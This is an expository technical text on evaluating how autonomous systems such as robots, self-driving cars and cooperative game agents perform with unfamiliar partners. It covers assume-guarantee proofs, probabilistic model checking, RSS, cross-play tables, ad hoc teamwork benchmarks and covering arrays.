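For example, a robot arm may be safe as long as no cart enters its cell while the arm is moving. If engineers prove that the cart never does so, they do not need to examine every combination of arm and cart positions. *Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) proves, for communicating programs, that the rule never gives a false conclusion and that a suitable assumption exists whenever the pair is safe. However, the complete description of M₂ counts as a suitable assumption, so the second result does not guarantee a small one. *Assume-Guarantee Abstraction Refinement for Probabilistic Systems* (2012) points out that finding a small assumption is the practical difficulty.

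The promises of interdependent systems are often circular. A is safe if B keeps its promise, and B keeps its promise if A does. The simplest rule does not allow this, because both promises can hold while the systems still fail. Suppose each of the two doorway robots promises to go through eventually, provided that the other does. If both wait forever, neither gets through the door, but neither has broken its promise, because its condition was never met.

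The usual fix is to put the promises in time order. Suppose two inspection drones are assigned to the east and west halves of a field, and each leaves its half only to dodge a drone that has already entered it. The promises are still circular, but each drone's promise about the next step depends only on what the other has done so far. Both drones start in their own halves and neither can be the first to leave, so neither ever leaves. This follows by induction, because if both promises have held up to step t, they hold at step t + 1.

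The argument would fail if each drone dodged because it predicted that the other was about to cross, since both might then cross at the same moment, with neither going first. Putting the promises in time order also does not help the doorway robots, because a promise to move "eventually" has no first moment at which it is broken. One remedy is to make one robot's promise unconditional, for instance with a serial-number rule that both manufacturers share.

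Someone also has to establish that the partner behaves as the proof assumes. This may be possible if the partner's designers supply a model that a program can check. If the partner is another company's trained policy, testers may only be able to try it in many situations. The proof about the pair would still be valid, but one of its premises would be supported only by the sample of situations tested.

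### Checking every state of a team

A model checker is a program that examines every state a model can reach. The survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) suggests that engineers choose model checking partly because it is automatic and easy to explain to people without mathematical training. For machines that sometimes fail by chance, a probabilistic model checker such as PRISM attaches probabilities to the steps between states and calculates how likely a property is to hold.

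*Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Multi-Robot Systems* (Giampapa, 2013) describes how a team at Carnegie Mellon University used PRISM to plan mine clearance. In one strategy, the robots moved together, with a leader doing all the work and a follower taking over if an explosion disabled it. The model's probability of covering the whole area without losing the team or missing a mine was highest with five robots and nearly as high with three. Improving the detection of mines helped more than improving their defusal. These results are useful before buying robots, but they come from a model, and the team was still running experiments to validate its approach.

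A much smaller invented version can be solved by hand. Two robots must clear three cells, one behind the other. At each attempt the leader clears the cell with probability 0.9 and is destroyed with probability 0.1, in which case the follower tries the same cell. The state consists of the number of cells left and the number of robots left. Write V(c, r) for the probability of finishing with c cells and r robots left. Then

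V(c, r) = 0.9 V(c − 1, r) + 0.1 V(c, r − 1),

with V = 1 when no cells remain and V = 0 when cells remain but no robots do. Working backwards from the end gives:

| Cells left | One robot | Two robots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.990 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 0.972 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.948 |

So the second robot raises the chance of success from about 73% to 95%. But this calculation assumes that an explosion never harms the follower. If one explosion in five also destroys the follower, the chance falls to about 90%. Testing one robot alone would not show how often this happens. Giampapa argues more generally that engineers can combine models of separate robots only when the robots are nearly independent, though they may be able to ignore an interaction that has little effect on the mission.

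The toy model has 11 reachable states, but the number grows quickly as robots are added, because the checker has to distinguish the combinations of all the robots' states. A robot on a 10 × 10 grid that can face four ways has 400 states. Two such robots have 160,000 joint states, three have 64 million, and five have about 10 trillion. *Probabilistic Model Checking for Complex Cognitive Tasks* (2016) reports times for a model of one robot and one human. Building the model took 20 hours on an 8 × 8 grid, with 16 million states, and 198 hours on an 11 × 11 grid, with 74 million. Storing the states more compactly, after a simplification, cut the build time for the larger model to 19 seconds, but checking a single property still took about four hours.

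Engineers can avoid listing the states by simulating random runs of the model and counting successes, a method called statistical model checking. About 10,000 runs are enough to estimate a probability to within one percentage point, at 95% confidence, however many states the model has. However, the search is no longer exhaustive, so a failure that occurs once in a million runs will probably not appear in 10,000.

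A model checker can also leave the partner's choices open and calculate the best and worst results over all of them. For the original doorway robot, which waits whenever it sees another robot, this range is too wide to be useful, because the robot gets through if the partner goes first and never does if the partner waits. But a robot that advances with probability 0.5 in each round has an even chance of doing the opposite of its partner, whatever the partner does. The two-round average for a pair of such robots therefore also holds with any partner that cannot predict the random choice. The tester can then predict the average delay without knowing the partner's policy, as long as the partner backs off after a meeting in the doorway.

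### An explicit assumption about other drivers

Self-driving cars can rarely ignore what other drivers will do, so their designers have to make assumptions about it. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed making those assumptions explicit. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), came from the driver-assistance company Mobileye and consists of rules that would prevent all collisions if every car followed them.

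The rule for following another car sets a minimum gap:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B).

Here v and w are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate at up to a during that time and then brakes at b or harder. The front car never brakes harder than B. The formula gives the minimum gap the rear car needs to stop in time in the worst case within those limits. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

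Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, with ρ = 1 second, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 m/s². The rear car may cover 81.5 metres before it stops and the front car 25, so the gap must be 56.5 metres. If the designer assumes that the front car brakes at no more than 6 m/s², the required gap falls to about 48 metres. The rear car's software and brakes are the same in both cases, so the difference of about 8 metres comes entirely from the assumption about the front car.

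One objection is that nobody knows the right values. Cautious values produce long gaps that other drivers will cut into, and bold ones void the guarantee in a real emergency stop. Researchers have responded by calibrating the values against recordings of human driving. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model, lists this work along with extensions for swerving and uncertain perception. Calibration can show how hard people usually brake, but it cannot guarantee that the next driver will stay within the limit.

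Critics can also point out that many road users will never follow the rules. The reply is that Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is meant to settle who is responsible for a collision. A car that follows RSS may still be hit, but it should not cause the collision. That aim makes sense for a manufacturer and a regulator, though a passenger may care more about avoiding a collision than about who is at fault.

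*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objects that the original proposal does not express its rules in formal logic, so engineers cannot derive the rules' consequences. The paper offers a logic of obligations and permissions for this purpose. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a proof, checked with the theorem prover KeYmaera X, that cars following the rules do not collide in the direction of travel. It also connects the formal model to simulation, so a counterexample found in one can be examined in the other.

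Even a complete proof of safety would leave much of the joint behaviour unpredicted. Two cars can avoid a collision but stay stuck because each keeps giving way to the other. A line of cars can keep safe gaps while a small dip in speed grows into a traffic jam.

### When the goals allow several outcomes

Engineers who do not know how a partner system responds, or what behaviour it is guaranteed to show, may still know its goals. They can then use game theory to reason from those goals to behaviour. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of policies in which no system would do better by changing its policy alone. Systems that are good at pursuing their goals should settle at an equilibrium, if they settle at all. However, there may be several equilibria, which makes the systems' joint behaviour harder to predict.

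Imagine two warehouse robots starting a shift in separate aisles. Each can go to a heavy pallet, which takes two robots to move, or to a stack of light boxes, which one robot can carry. Neither can see the other's choice. Both have the same goal, to maximize the number of items the pair delivers per hour:

| | Robot B goes to the pallet | Robot B goes to the boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot A goes to the pallet** | 20 | 6 |
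| **Robot A goes to the boxes** | 6 | 12 |

Both robots going to the pallet is an equilibrium, since the total would fall from 20 to 6 if one switched to the boxes. Both going to the boxes is also an equilibrium, since the total would fall from 12 to 6 if one switched to the pallet. The robots can therefore remain stuck in the worse arrangement even though they have the same objective.

Each robot's best option depends on the probability, q, that it assigns to its partner going to the pallet. Going to the pallet yields 6 + 14q items an hour on average and going to the boxes yields 12 − 6q, so the pallet is better when q is above 0.3. If robot A's model of its partner puts q at 0.4 and robot B's puts it at 0.2, A goes to the pallet and B goes to the boxes. Each choice is the best one given that robot's estimate, but together they deliver 6 items an hour, the lowest figure in the table.

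In a third equilibrium, each robot goes to the pallet with probability 0.3. Neither can gain by changing its behaviour alone, but they make different choices 42% of the time and deliver an average of 10.2 items an hour. An engineer who knew the robots' goals perfectly could therefore only narrow the average to 20, 12 or 10.2 items an hour, and could not rule out 6 if the robots had not yet adapted to each other.

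Extra information can settle how the robots will behave together. They might share a convention, have learned from earlier shifts together, or exchange messages, as aircraft collision-avoidance systems do so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends. Without any of these, if two fleets need a convention for each of ten situations, and each situation has two equally good options, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of conventions. Fleets that chose at random would agree on all ten once in 1,024 times on average. In experiments, separately trained partners do fail because their conventions don't match.

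Software can search for equilibria and evaluate strategies, but it does not remove the ambiguity. *Multi-Agent Verification and Control with Probabilistic Model Checking* (2023) reports that several tools now support games in which the agents take turns. It lists reasoning about how agents' strategies depend on each other as one of the remaining challenges.

### Which predictions can a test refute?

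The methods need different facts about the partner, and different observations would count against them:

| Basis of the prediction | What engineers must know about the partner | What would refute the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Measured dynamics | How it responds to disturbances of different sizes and durations | A dip shrinks where the model says it will grow, or the reverse |
| Assume-guarantee proof | A promise that it always keeps | The pair fails although every promise held |
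| Probabilistic model | Its possible actions and their probabilities | Results too far from the predicted rate to be chance |
| RSS | Limits on its braking and other actions | A collision in which every car stayed within the limits |
| Game theory | Its goals and its expectations about others | The pair settles where one system could do better by changing |

The RSS formula assumes that the front car brakes no harder than B. If the front car brakes harder than that and the cars collide, the assumption was false on that road, but the collision does not refute the formula. Testers therefore need to record whether each assumption held as well as whether the trial succeeded. Otherwise they cannot tell whether the proof was mistaken or the other system violated an assumption, and these two problems need different fixes.

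Some predictions also take more testing to refute than others. Gunter and colleagues needed only one run with eight cars to show that their simulation had underestimated the final dip. The two versions of the mine-clearing model predict success rates of 95% and 90%, depending on whether explosions can harm the follower. If the true rate is 90%, a tester would need about 250 missions to have an 80% chance of rejecting the 95% prediction at the usual 5% significance level. It would take much less testing to measure directly how often explosions harm the follower, by setting off some charges with a second robot parked behind the first.

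The pallet example is harder to test usefully, because the theory is consistent with a pair of robots settling on either the boxes or the pallet. A tester can refute the claim that the robots will reach some equilibrium, but the buyer wants to know which one. To predict that, the tester has to find out what each robot expects its partner to do, and the most direct way is to run it with partners and observe its behaviour.

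## Which partners should a system be tested with?

Each doorway robot passed with a dummy and failed with a copy of itself, so a tester's choice of partner can determine the result. There are five main kinds to choose from:

| Partner | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted partner | How the system handles a known behaviour, repeated exactly | Behaviour that nobody thought to script |
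| Copy of the system | Deadlocks between identical policies | Clashes of convention, since copies share one |
| Separately trained system | Conventions that arose by chance in training | Habits common to everything trained the same way |
| Held-out population | Whether skill carries over to new partners | Kinds of partner that the population lacks |
| Actual future partner | The clashes that users will experience | Partners that do not exist yet |

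A held-out population is a set of partners that developers keep out of their system's training and reserve for testing it.

If a warehouse will contain two known fleets and both are available, the tester should run them together and needs few substitutes. More often, some future partners do not exist yet or belong to a competitor who will not lend them, so the tester needs substitutes. Some simulated driving tests, for instance, fill the road with copies of one driving system.

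*ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares the stand-in partners that researchers had used in cooperative games. The team rated human players as varied and realistic, but expensive and impossible to reproduce exactly. Randomly acting agents cost little but do not resemble the partners a system will meet in use. Hand-written specialists can match the intended use, but they take a lot of work and are hard to adapt to a new task. These ratings are the team's own judgement, and the team rated its own toolkit highest.

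### Swapping one member of a team

Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010), in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, challenged researchers to build an agent that cooperates well with teammates it has never met. They called the problem ad hoc teamwork. One of their examples is a group of rescue robots that arrive at an earthquake from different parts of the world. Some teammates may be old machines that nobody can reprogram, so the newcomer has to adapt to them. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (2022) counted 464 papers that used the phrase "ad hoc teamwork".

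Stone and colleagues also proposed a way to compare two candidates for the newcomer's place:

1. Sample a task, such as a football match against a particular opponent.
2. Draw a team of at least two from a pool of possible teammates, accepting only teams whose expected score reaches a set minimum.
3. Remove one member at random.
4. Put the first candidate in the empty place, run the task and add the team's score to that candidate's total. Do the same with the second candidate.
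5. Repeat with new tasks and teams. The candidate with the higher total is the better ad hoc teammate for that pool and that range of tasks.

The minimum score excludes teams that could not have done the task anyway. Both candidates also face the same tasks with the same teammates, which removes much of the luck from the comparison. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, mostly because some tasks are harder than others, while the difference between the candidates' scores on the same task has a standard deviation of 2. Comparing them on shared tasks then takes about a fiftieth as many runs, for the same precision, as giving each candidate its own random tasks.

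The result can still mislead. Because the procedure adds up the scores, a candidate can win despite failing completely with some teammates. If one candidate scores 20 with nine teammates and 0 with the tenth, its total of 180 beats the 170 of a rival that scores 17 with each of the ten. A candidate may also win through individual ability. A fast robot that can do the task alone can raise the team's score while ignoring its teammates. Running each candidate alone as well would expose this. For language-model agents, *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) uses solo runs to avoid mistaking a lack of individual ability for poor teamwork, and scores a model's teamwork only on tasks that it can complete by itself.

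Researchers still use the procedure, for example in *RecBayes* (2025). *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) refines it by testing the candidate in every team position and averaging the results, which matters when positions involve different jobs. The procedure is also limited to one newcomer at a time. *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) points out that earlier methods all assumed a single newcomer, whereas a delivery company might add a dozen robots to a shared building at once.

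### Reading a cross-play table

Cross-play, unlike self-play, pairs a system with others that different people developed or that came from a separate training run. A cross-play table shows the score of every pair. In this invented one, three agents each score 20 in self-play:

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent A** | 20 | 5 | 18 |
| **Agent B** | 5 | 20 | 6 |
| **Agent C** | 18 | 6 | 20 |

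The mean falls from 20 in self-play to (5 + 18 + 6)/3, or about 9.7, in cross-play. No pair scores close to 9.7. A and C work together almost as well as copies do, probably because they have similar conventions, and B works badly with both.

If a fourth agent, D, shared B's convention and scored 18 with B, 5 with A and 6 with C, the mean of the six mixed pairs would still be about 9.7. But B would no longer be the only exception. The agents would be evenly split, and neither pair would have the better claim to be the standard. With three agents, B's developer might reasonably change B, whereas with four the developers need to agree on a convention. A tester who reports only the mean cannot distinguish these situations. The mean also depends on which cells are included. Adding the self-play scores would raise it from 9.7 to 13.1 in the three-agent table.

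The report should list the score with the worst partner separately because users run a system with particular partners, not an average of them. A warehouse that pairs A with B will get a score of 5 on every shift, even though A does well with C in another building. If the score measures safety, a single bad pairing may rule out a system.

A system's worst score can only stay the same or fall as testers add partners, so two systems' worst scores are comparable only if both were tested with the same set. A low score may also mean that the partner does badly with every teammate. Wang and colleagues therefore divide the team's score by the score that the same partner achieves with its best response. If C scores 6 with a partner that could reach 20, the ratio is 0.3 and C is probably at fault. If the partner can reach only 7 with any teammate, the ratio is 0.86 and C is doing about as well as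 possible.

The best response to a partner is usually unknown, so researchers train an agent specifically for each partner and use its score as an estimate of the best possible score. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library and set of test partners for ad hoc teamwork, reports that training such an agent from scratch often gives too low an estimate, which makes the system under test look better than it is. For example, if the system scores 12 and the trained agent scores 15, the ratio of their scores is 0.8, but if the best possible score is 20, the ratio should be 0.6.

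### Skilled agents with incompatible habits

Programs that learned chess or Go by playing against themselves have beaten human experts. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) explained why this success might not carry over to cooperation. A program benefits when its opponent makes a mistake, but if a teammate makes a mistake the program did not expect, both suffer. In one of their illustrations, an agent chooses a branch where perfect teamwork would earn 8 points, but the human then takes the wrong turn and they earn 1, the worst possible outcome.

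To test the idea, they built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, and serve it for 20 points. Five kitchen layouts required different kinds of coordination, from not bumping into each other to passing onions across a counter. They recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each layout, split the recordings in half, and trained a model on each half to imitate human play. They used one model as a training partner and held out the other as a "human proxy" for testing.

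Agents trained in self-play did very well when paired with copies of themselves and much worse with the proxy. Agents trained with the imitation model did better with the proxy, even though that model was crude. The researchers then paired 60 people with one kind of agent each. The agents trained with the imitation model again scored significantly higher overall than those trained in self-play, but their advantage was smaller than in simulation. They were clearly ahead in three layouts and about level with the best alternative in the other two.

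The failures were often mundane. In one kitchen, the self-play agents had learned to use only the top pot, so they stood waiting for soup from it while the person filled the bottom one. In another, they had learned to rely on everyone walking around the counter in the same direction, so they kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

Carroll and colleagues suspect that the difference was smaller with real people because people learned an agent's habits and adjusted to them, which the proxy could not do. A proxy that does not adapt can therefore make a system look worse than it will be in use. The proxies also sometimes got stuck repeating one action, so the team had to add a rule that made them move at random when stuck.

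Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, studied how separately trained agents coordinate when they haven't practised together. In their simplest game, two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and one is worth 0.9. Agents trained in self-play settle on one of the nine and score 1 point when paired with copies of themselves, but two agents from separate runs will usually have settled on different levers and score nothing. The sensible choice with a stranger is the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that both can single out.

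Their training method, other-play, leads agents to this choice by shuffling the labels of interchangeable options separately for each player, so an agent cannot rely on its partner to pick "lever 3". They applied the method to Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own, and give each other a limited number of hints about colour or number. Other-play shuffles the colours because they are interchangeable.

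The team trained 12 versions of an agent with each of four methods, varying the network design and the random starting point. They then ran 10,000 games for every pair of versions trained by the same method. SAD was the leading method at the time. The side task taught agents to predict which cards were playable.

| Training method | Self-play | Cross-play | Cross-play without the worst version |
|---|---|---|---|
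| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 3.02 |
| SAD and other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 18.28 |
| SAD and side task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 21.09 |
| SAD and both | 24.06 | 22.07 | 22.49 |

A tester who measured only self-play would find the four methods equally good. The last column also shows that removing one incompatible version raises the average by more than 3 points for the side-task method but by less than half a point for the combined method.

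Hu and colleagues then recruited 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts, to play one game with each of two agents. The agent trained with other-play averaged 15.75 points with them, and an agent from the earlier self-play work averaged 9.15. The second agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with versions of itself that differed only in their random starting point. Some of the drop reflects the human players' skill, since the other-play agent also scored lower with people than such agents usually did with each other. But the second agent's score with such similar agents was little indication of how badly it would do with people. The team treats cross-play as an easy first check. An agent that cannot cooperate with others from its own training method is unlikely to cooperate with strangers, but passing the check is much weaker evidence that it will.

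### Meeting an unfamiliar population

When many systems interact, the result also depends on how many of them are unfamiliar to the system being tested. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a carmaker that does not know whether its self-driving cars will be a small minority on the road or the majority. The paper's test suite, Melting Pot, has 21 simulated worlds, each for between two and sixteen players. Developers may train in these worlds without limit. The testers then fill some of the places with held-out agents, which the developers have never encountered. This produced about 85 test scenarios.

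In "visitor" scenarios, the systems under test are outnumbered and usually have to fit in with local conventions. In "resident" scenarios, they are the majority and have to cope with a few strangers. "Universalization" scenarios fill every place with copies of a single policy to find out what would happen if everyone behaved that way.

Several agents scored well with their training partners but poorly in the test scenarios. In two games, agents trained to maximize the group's reward did about as well in training as agents trained to maximize their own. With unfamiliar partners, the group-reward agents fell much closer to the level of random play, because they had only ever met cooperators and the new partners exploited them. But in a game about cleaning a shared river, only the group-reward agents learned to do significantly better than random.

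In the universalization scenarios, agents play with copies of themselves. In one of these, a game about running chemical reactions, agents trained with one method did badly, although they did well with their training companions and with held-out partners. Some had specialized in one part of the work and relied on others to do the rest. A fleet operator should therefore test a system with copies of itself even if it already works well with unfamiliar partners.

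Melting Pot can also measure how the held-out agents fare when the system under test joins them. A car might merge quickly every time by forcing the cars behind it to brake. Its own score would be excellent, but measuring the other cars' delays would show that it slows them down.

### Partners that call for different responses

Adding partners helps only if they test different things. Suppose a robot that needs to go through a doorway meets one partner that stops a metre from the door and another that stops two metres away. They look different, but the best response to both is to go through. Two other partners might look identical, but one follows the rule "lower serial number first" and the other follows "higher serial number first". These two call for opposite responses, so they make a more useful pair.

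Wang and colleagues built this idea into their toolkit. They trained each potential partner to play the game well, but added a bonus or penalty for particular events, such as picking up a plate in Overcooked. They also trained a second agent with each partner, rewarded only for the game itself, to approximate the best response to that partner. They then chose a set of partners whose best responses were as varied as possible.

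The measure of variety is a determinant, a number calculated from a table of similarities. With two partners, and with behaviour scores scaled to the same length, it is

diversity = 1 − c²,

where c is the similarity of the two best responses, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If c is 0.95, the diversity is about 0.10, so the second partner adds little. If c is 0.2, it is 0.96. The team also included half-trained versions of the chosen partners, so that the set would cover different levels of skill.

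As a check, they ranked five training methods by their scores with human players and compared that ranking with those from different sets of artificial partners. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. In one Overcooked kitchen, the correlation was 1.00 for their partners, 0.60 for imitation-based human proxies, and 0.10 for partners trained in self-play. In another kitchen, the correlations were 0.90, 0.90 and 0.70, respectively. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because with only five methods, swapping two adjacent ones lowers the correlation from 1.00 to 0.90. Even a set of partners that ranks the methods correctly could overestimate how well every method will do with people.

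Wang and colleagues also ran a three-against-one football exercise, where an agent trained in self-play reached only 0.20 of the best-response score with unfamiliar teammates. Six methods designed for unfamiliar partners reached between 0.66 and 0.81. In Overcooked, such methods did worse, relative to the best response, with expert partners than with moderately skilled ones, so testing with mostly moderately skilled partners could make a system look better than it is. The choice of task mattered too, because the methods scored almost the same in two of the standard kitchens, which required so little coordination that even self-play agents coped.

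The partners should differ in preferences as well as skill. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup. An agent trained only with partners that pursued the highest score ignored the person's actions and added onions, which produced worthless mixed soups. Testing with a partner that prefers tomatoes would have exposed the problem, even if tomato soup was not the highest-scoring strategy.

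Testers can also build partners around known conventions. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) describes two such partners, one that mostly hints at numbers and one that hints at colours. The number-hinting convention emerged by itself. To get the colour-hinting one, the researchers had to reward the agent with an extra 0.25 points for each colour hint, then train it for another 24 hours without the bonus. Different runs gave inconsistent results, so the training instructions may not be enough to recreate a partner, and anyone who wants to repeat such a test should keep the trained one.

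Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to choose which events to reward, and that no list will cover everything partners might do. Their partners also keep the game's ordinary reward, so they always have an incentive to help the task succeed. That suits a test of teamwork, but an autonomous car also shares the road with drivers who do not care whether others reach their destinations.

### How much should each partner count?

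*JaxAHT* describes equal weighting of all test partners as common practice. It is a reasonable default when nobody knows who the partners will be. If the tester has an estimate, the expected score is

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ,

where sⱼ is the score with partner j and wⱼ is the share of encounters that will involve it. In the three-agent table, C scores 18 with A and 6 with B. Equal weights give 12. If 90% of C's encounters will be with A, the expected score is 16.8, and if 90% will be with B, it is 7.2.

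An equally weighted average also depends on how the tester assembled the set. If the set contains A, B and two near-copies of A, and C scores 18 with each copy, C's average rises to 15 even though C has not improved. Choosing partners whose best responses differ reduces this problem, but those partners may still not be equally common in use.

The right weights can change as a product becomes more common. Suppose encounters are random and C makes up a fraction f of the machines in a building, with A and B sharing the rest equally. C's expected score is then 20f + 12(1 − f), which is 12.4 when f is 5% and 18.4 when f is 80%. The original doorway robot's expected score would fall as it became more common, because it gets stuck only when it meets another of its kind.

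A partner's share of encounters should affect how its results are weighted more than how many trials it gets. If a difficult partner accounts for 1% of encounters, 1,000 trials allocated in proportion to encounters will include it about ten times. If the system fails in 20% of its encounters with that partner, there is about an 11% chance that all ten trials will succeed. It is better to run 100 trials with the difficult partner and multiply the measured failure rate by 1% when calculating the expected score. The tester can then report the expected score and the worst score from the same data.

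Testers also have to choose between more partners and more trials with each. If they draw k partners at random and run n games with each, the standard error of the average score is

√(σₚ²/k + σ₉²/(kn)),

where σₚ is the spread of average scores between partners and σ₉ is the spread between games with one partner. Suppose σₚ is 6 points and σ₉ is 3. With two partners and 500 games each, the standard error is 4.2 points. With 20 partners and 50 games each, it is 1.3. Both tests take 1,000 games, but extra games with the same two partners cannot show how a third would behave.

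### Can developers train for the test?

If a system is always tested with the same partners, developers who know those partners can tune the system to them and score well without making it any better with others. Leibo and colleagues showed how large this effect can be. They trained some agents directly on individual test scenarios to estimate the best achievable score, and in two of the competitive games these agents scored far above agents that had trained without access to the test partners.

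One option is to keep the partners secret. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, trained human-like Hanabi partners on more than 147,000 games from an online community. They released only 3,079 of the games and kept the partners on their own server. Developers must register an experiment in advance to get 1,000 games with the partners, and the scores go on a public leaderboard.

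Keeping the test partners secret makes it harder to tune a system to them, but it doesn't make them more representative. There are only two hidden partners for two-player games and two for three-player games, and all were trained on games between players who use one family of conventions. Dizdarević and colleagues reply that players combine these conventions in different ways, so the recordings contain a variety of styles. That may be enough to test cooperation with this community, but a system could do well on the test and still fail with people who learned the game at home.

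Another option is to publish some of the test and keep the rest private. The language-model benchmark that uses solo runs has 160 public tasks and 80 private ones, and reports both scores. A system that does much better on the public tasks was probably tuned to them or trained on them. Private tasks address familiarity with the tasks, but a test of teamwork also needs unfamiliar partners. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) tests new teammates and new kitchen layouts separately. Without that separation, an agent that gets lost in a new kitchen might be mistaken for a bad teammate.

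Testers can also generate new partners for each test from a published recipe, such as the event bonuses that Wang and colleagues use. Developers can then train on the recipe, but this is less worrying than training on a fixed list of partners. If the recipe covers the partners that the system will meet, developers should prepare for all of them anyway. If it does not, each new set of partners will have the same gaps. The best protection is to keep adding partners from outside the recipe, including real products as they become available.

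### Results with unfamiliar partners in 2025 and 2026

In Hanabi, agents can average 24.61 out of 25 with the partners they trained with. But in 2025, Dizdarević and colleagues described play with unfamiliar partners, especially people, as unsolved, and the methods they tried had significant difficulty with their human-like partners. One of those methods used DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, so the results do not show how well newer models would do. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) extends the question to language-model agents that must coordinate by talking.

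Researchers have made progress on particular tasks. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) reports a study with 119 people in which an agent that adapted to its partner's strategy achieved significantly higher team scores than both alternatives. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) makes the problem harder by letting the partner move out of view, as it would behind a warehouse shelf. The agent estimates where the hidden partner is and what it tends to do, and it had the highest average score of the methods compared on three benchmarks.

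No general solution has emerged from this work. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) observe that training with more diverse partners often fails to produce reliable cooperation with new ones. They report better results from changing the situations that agents experience in training. *JaxAHT*, the broadest recent comparison, gave the competing methods equal computing budgets and tested them with scripted, trained and human-derived partners in Overcooked, Hanabi and a food-gathering game. No method was consistently the best, and methods that build a model of the partner helped mainly when the partners had distinct roles. The training method is therefore not enough to show that a system will cooperate with unfamiliar partners, so testers still have to run the system with them.

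## How do testers find the interactions that fail?

Testers who know which partners matter still have to choose which of them to put together, and in what situation. Suppose five carmakers each have three versions of their driving software on the road. Those 15 variants can form 120 pairs and 3,060 groups of four, counting those with more than one copy of the same variant. Each group can meet at any junction, speed or time of day, so nobody can run every encounter. Testers can instead pick a small set of tests that includes every combination of a few choices, or have a program search for encounters that go wrong.

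### Covering every pair

Each variant's position at a four-way junction matters because a car turning left across traffic has a harder task than one going straight on. Any of 15 variants can take each of the four positions, so there are 15⁴ = 50,625 possible line-ups.

Combinatorial interaction testing reduces this number by covering only a few choices at a time. Its main tool is the covering array, which *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) defines as a set of tests that includes every valid combination of values for any group of factors of a given size. A factor is one choice, such as the variant in the northern position. The group's size is the array's strength, so an array of strength 2 covers every pair. *Two-stage algorithms for covering array construction* (Sarkar and Colbourn, 2016) explains that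 engineers use these arrays for software whose components each work correctly but may cause a fault together.

With only three variants, A, B and C, there are 81 line-ups, but nine tests cover every pair:

| Test | North | East | South | West |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A | A |
| 2 | A | B | B | C |
| 3 | A | C | C | B |
| 4 | B | A | B | B |
| 5 | B | B | C | A |
| 6 | B | C | A | C |
| 7 | C | A | C | C |
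| 8 | C | B | A | B |
| 9 | C | C | B | A |

Whichever two columns a reader picks, each of the nine possible pairs appears in them exactly once.

The same construction works for 15 variants. Number them from 0 to 14, let i and j each run through all 15 numbers, and fill the four positions with

i, j, i + j, i + 2j,

counting on from 0 again after 14. Any two of these values determine i and j, so no pair of variants occurs twice in the same two positions. This gives 15 × 15 = 225 tests. No smaller set would do, because two positions alone have 225 pairs of variants. Covering every combination of three variants would take 15³ = 3,375 tests.

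Covering every pair instead of every combination avoids even more tests once the tester adds features of the scenario. Six further settings with five values each, such as the speed of approach and the density of traffic, bring the total to about 791 million combinations, but covering every pair still takes a minimum of 225 tests. According to Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, actual arrays may need two or three times the minimum.

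### Do failures depend on only a few factors?

Testing every pair of settings is useful only if most failures depend on no more than two factors. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a microwave oven that fails when the power is on high and the timer is at 20 minutes. Tests that cover every pair will include that combination and find the failure, whatever the other settings are.

Testers compared records of real failures to see how many conditions it took to cause each one. Among 109 recalls of medical devices, testing every pair of settings would have detected 97% of the flaws. In a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the failures, and none needed more than six. Kuhn and Reilly (2002) estimated that testing every combination of four values would detect more than 95% of the errors in those two programs. In *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and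 Assurance*, NIST, the American standards institute, uses the term "interaction rule" for this pattern, in which most failures involve only a few conditions. But it warns that even testing combinations of four to six values cannot guarantee that every defect will be found. The tests of deep-learning systems described in *TestifAI* (2026) are based on the same assumption that most failures involve few conditions.

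The records may over-represent simple failures. Of 342 recalls of software-controlled devices, only 109 had enough information to show how many conditions combined to cause the failure. A failure that depends on six conditions at once is harder to reproduce than a simple one, so it is probably more likely to be among the other 233.

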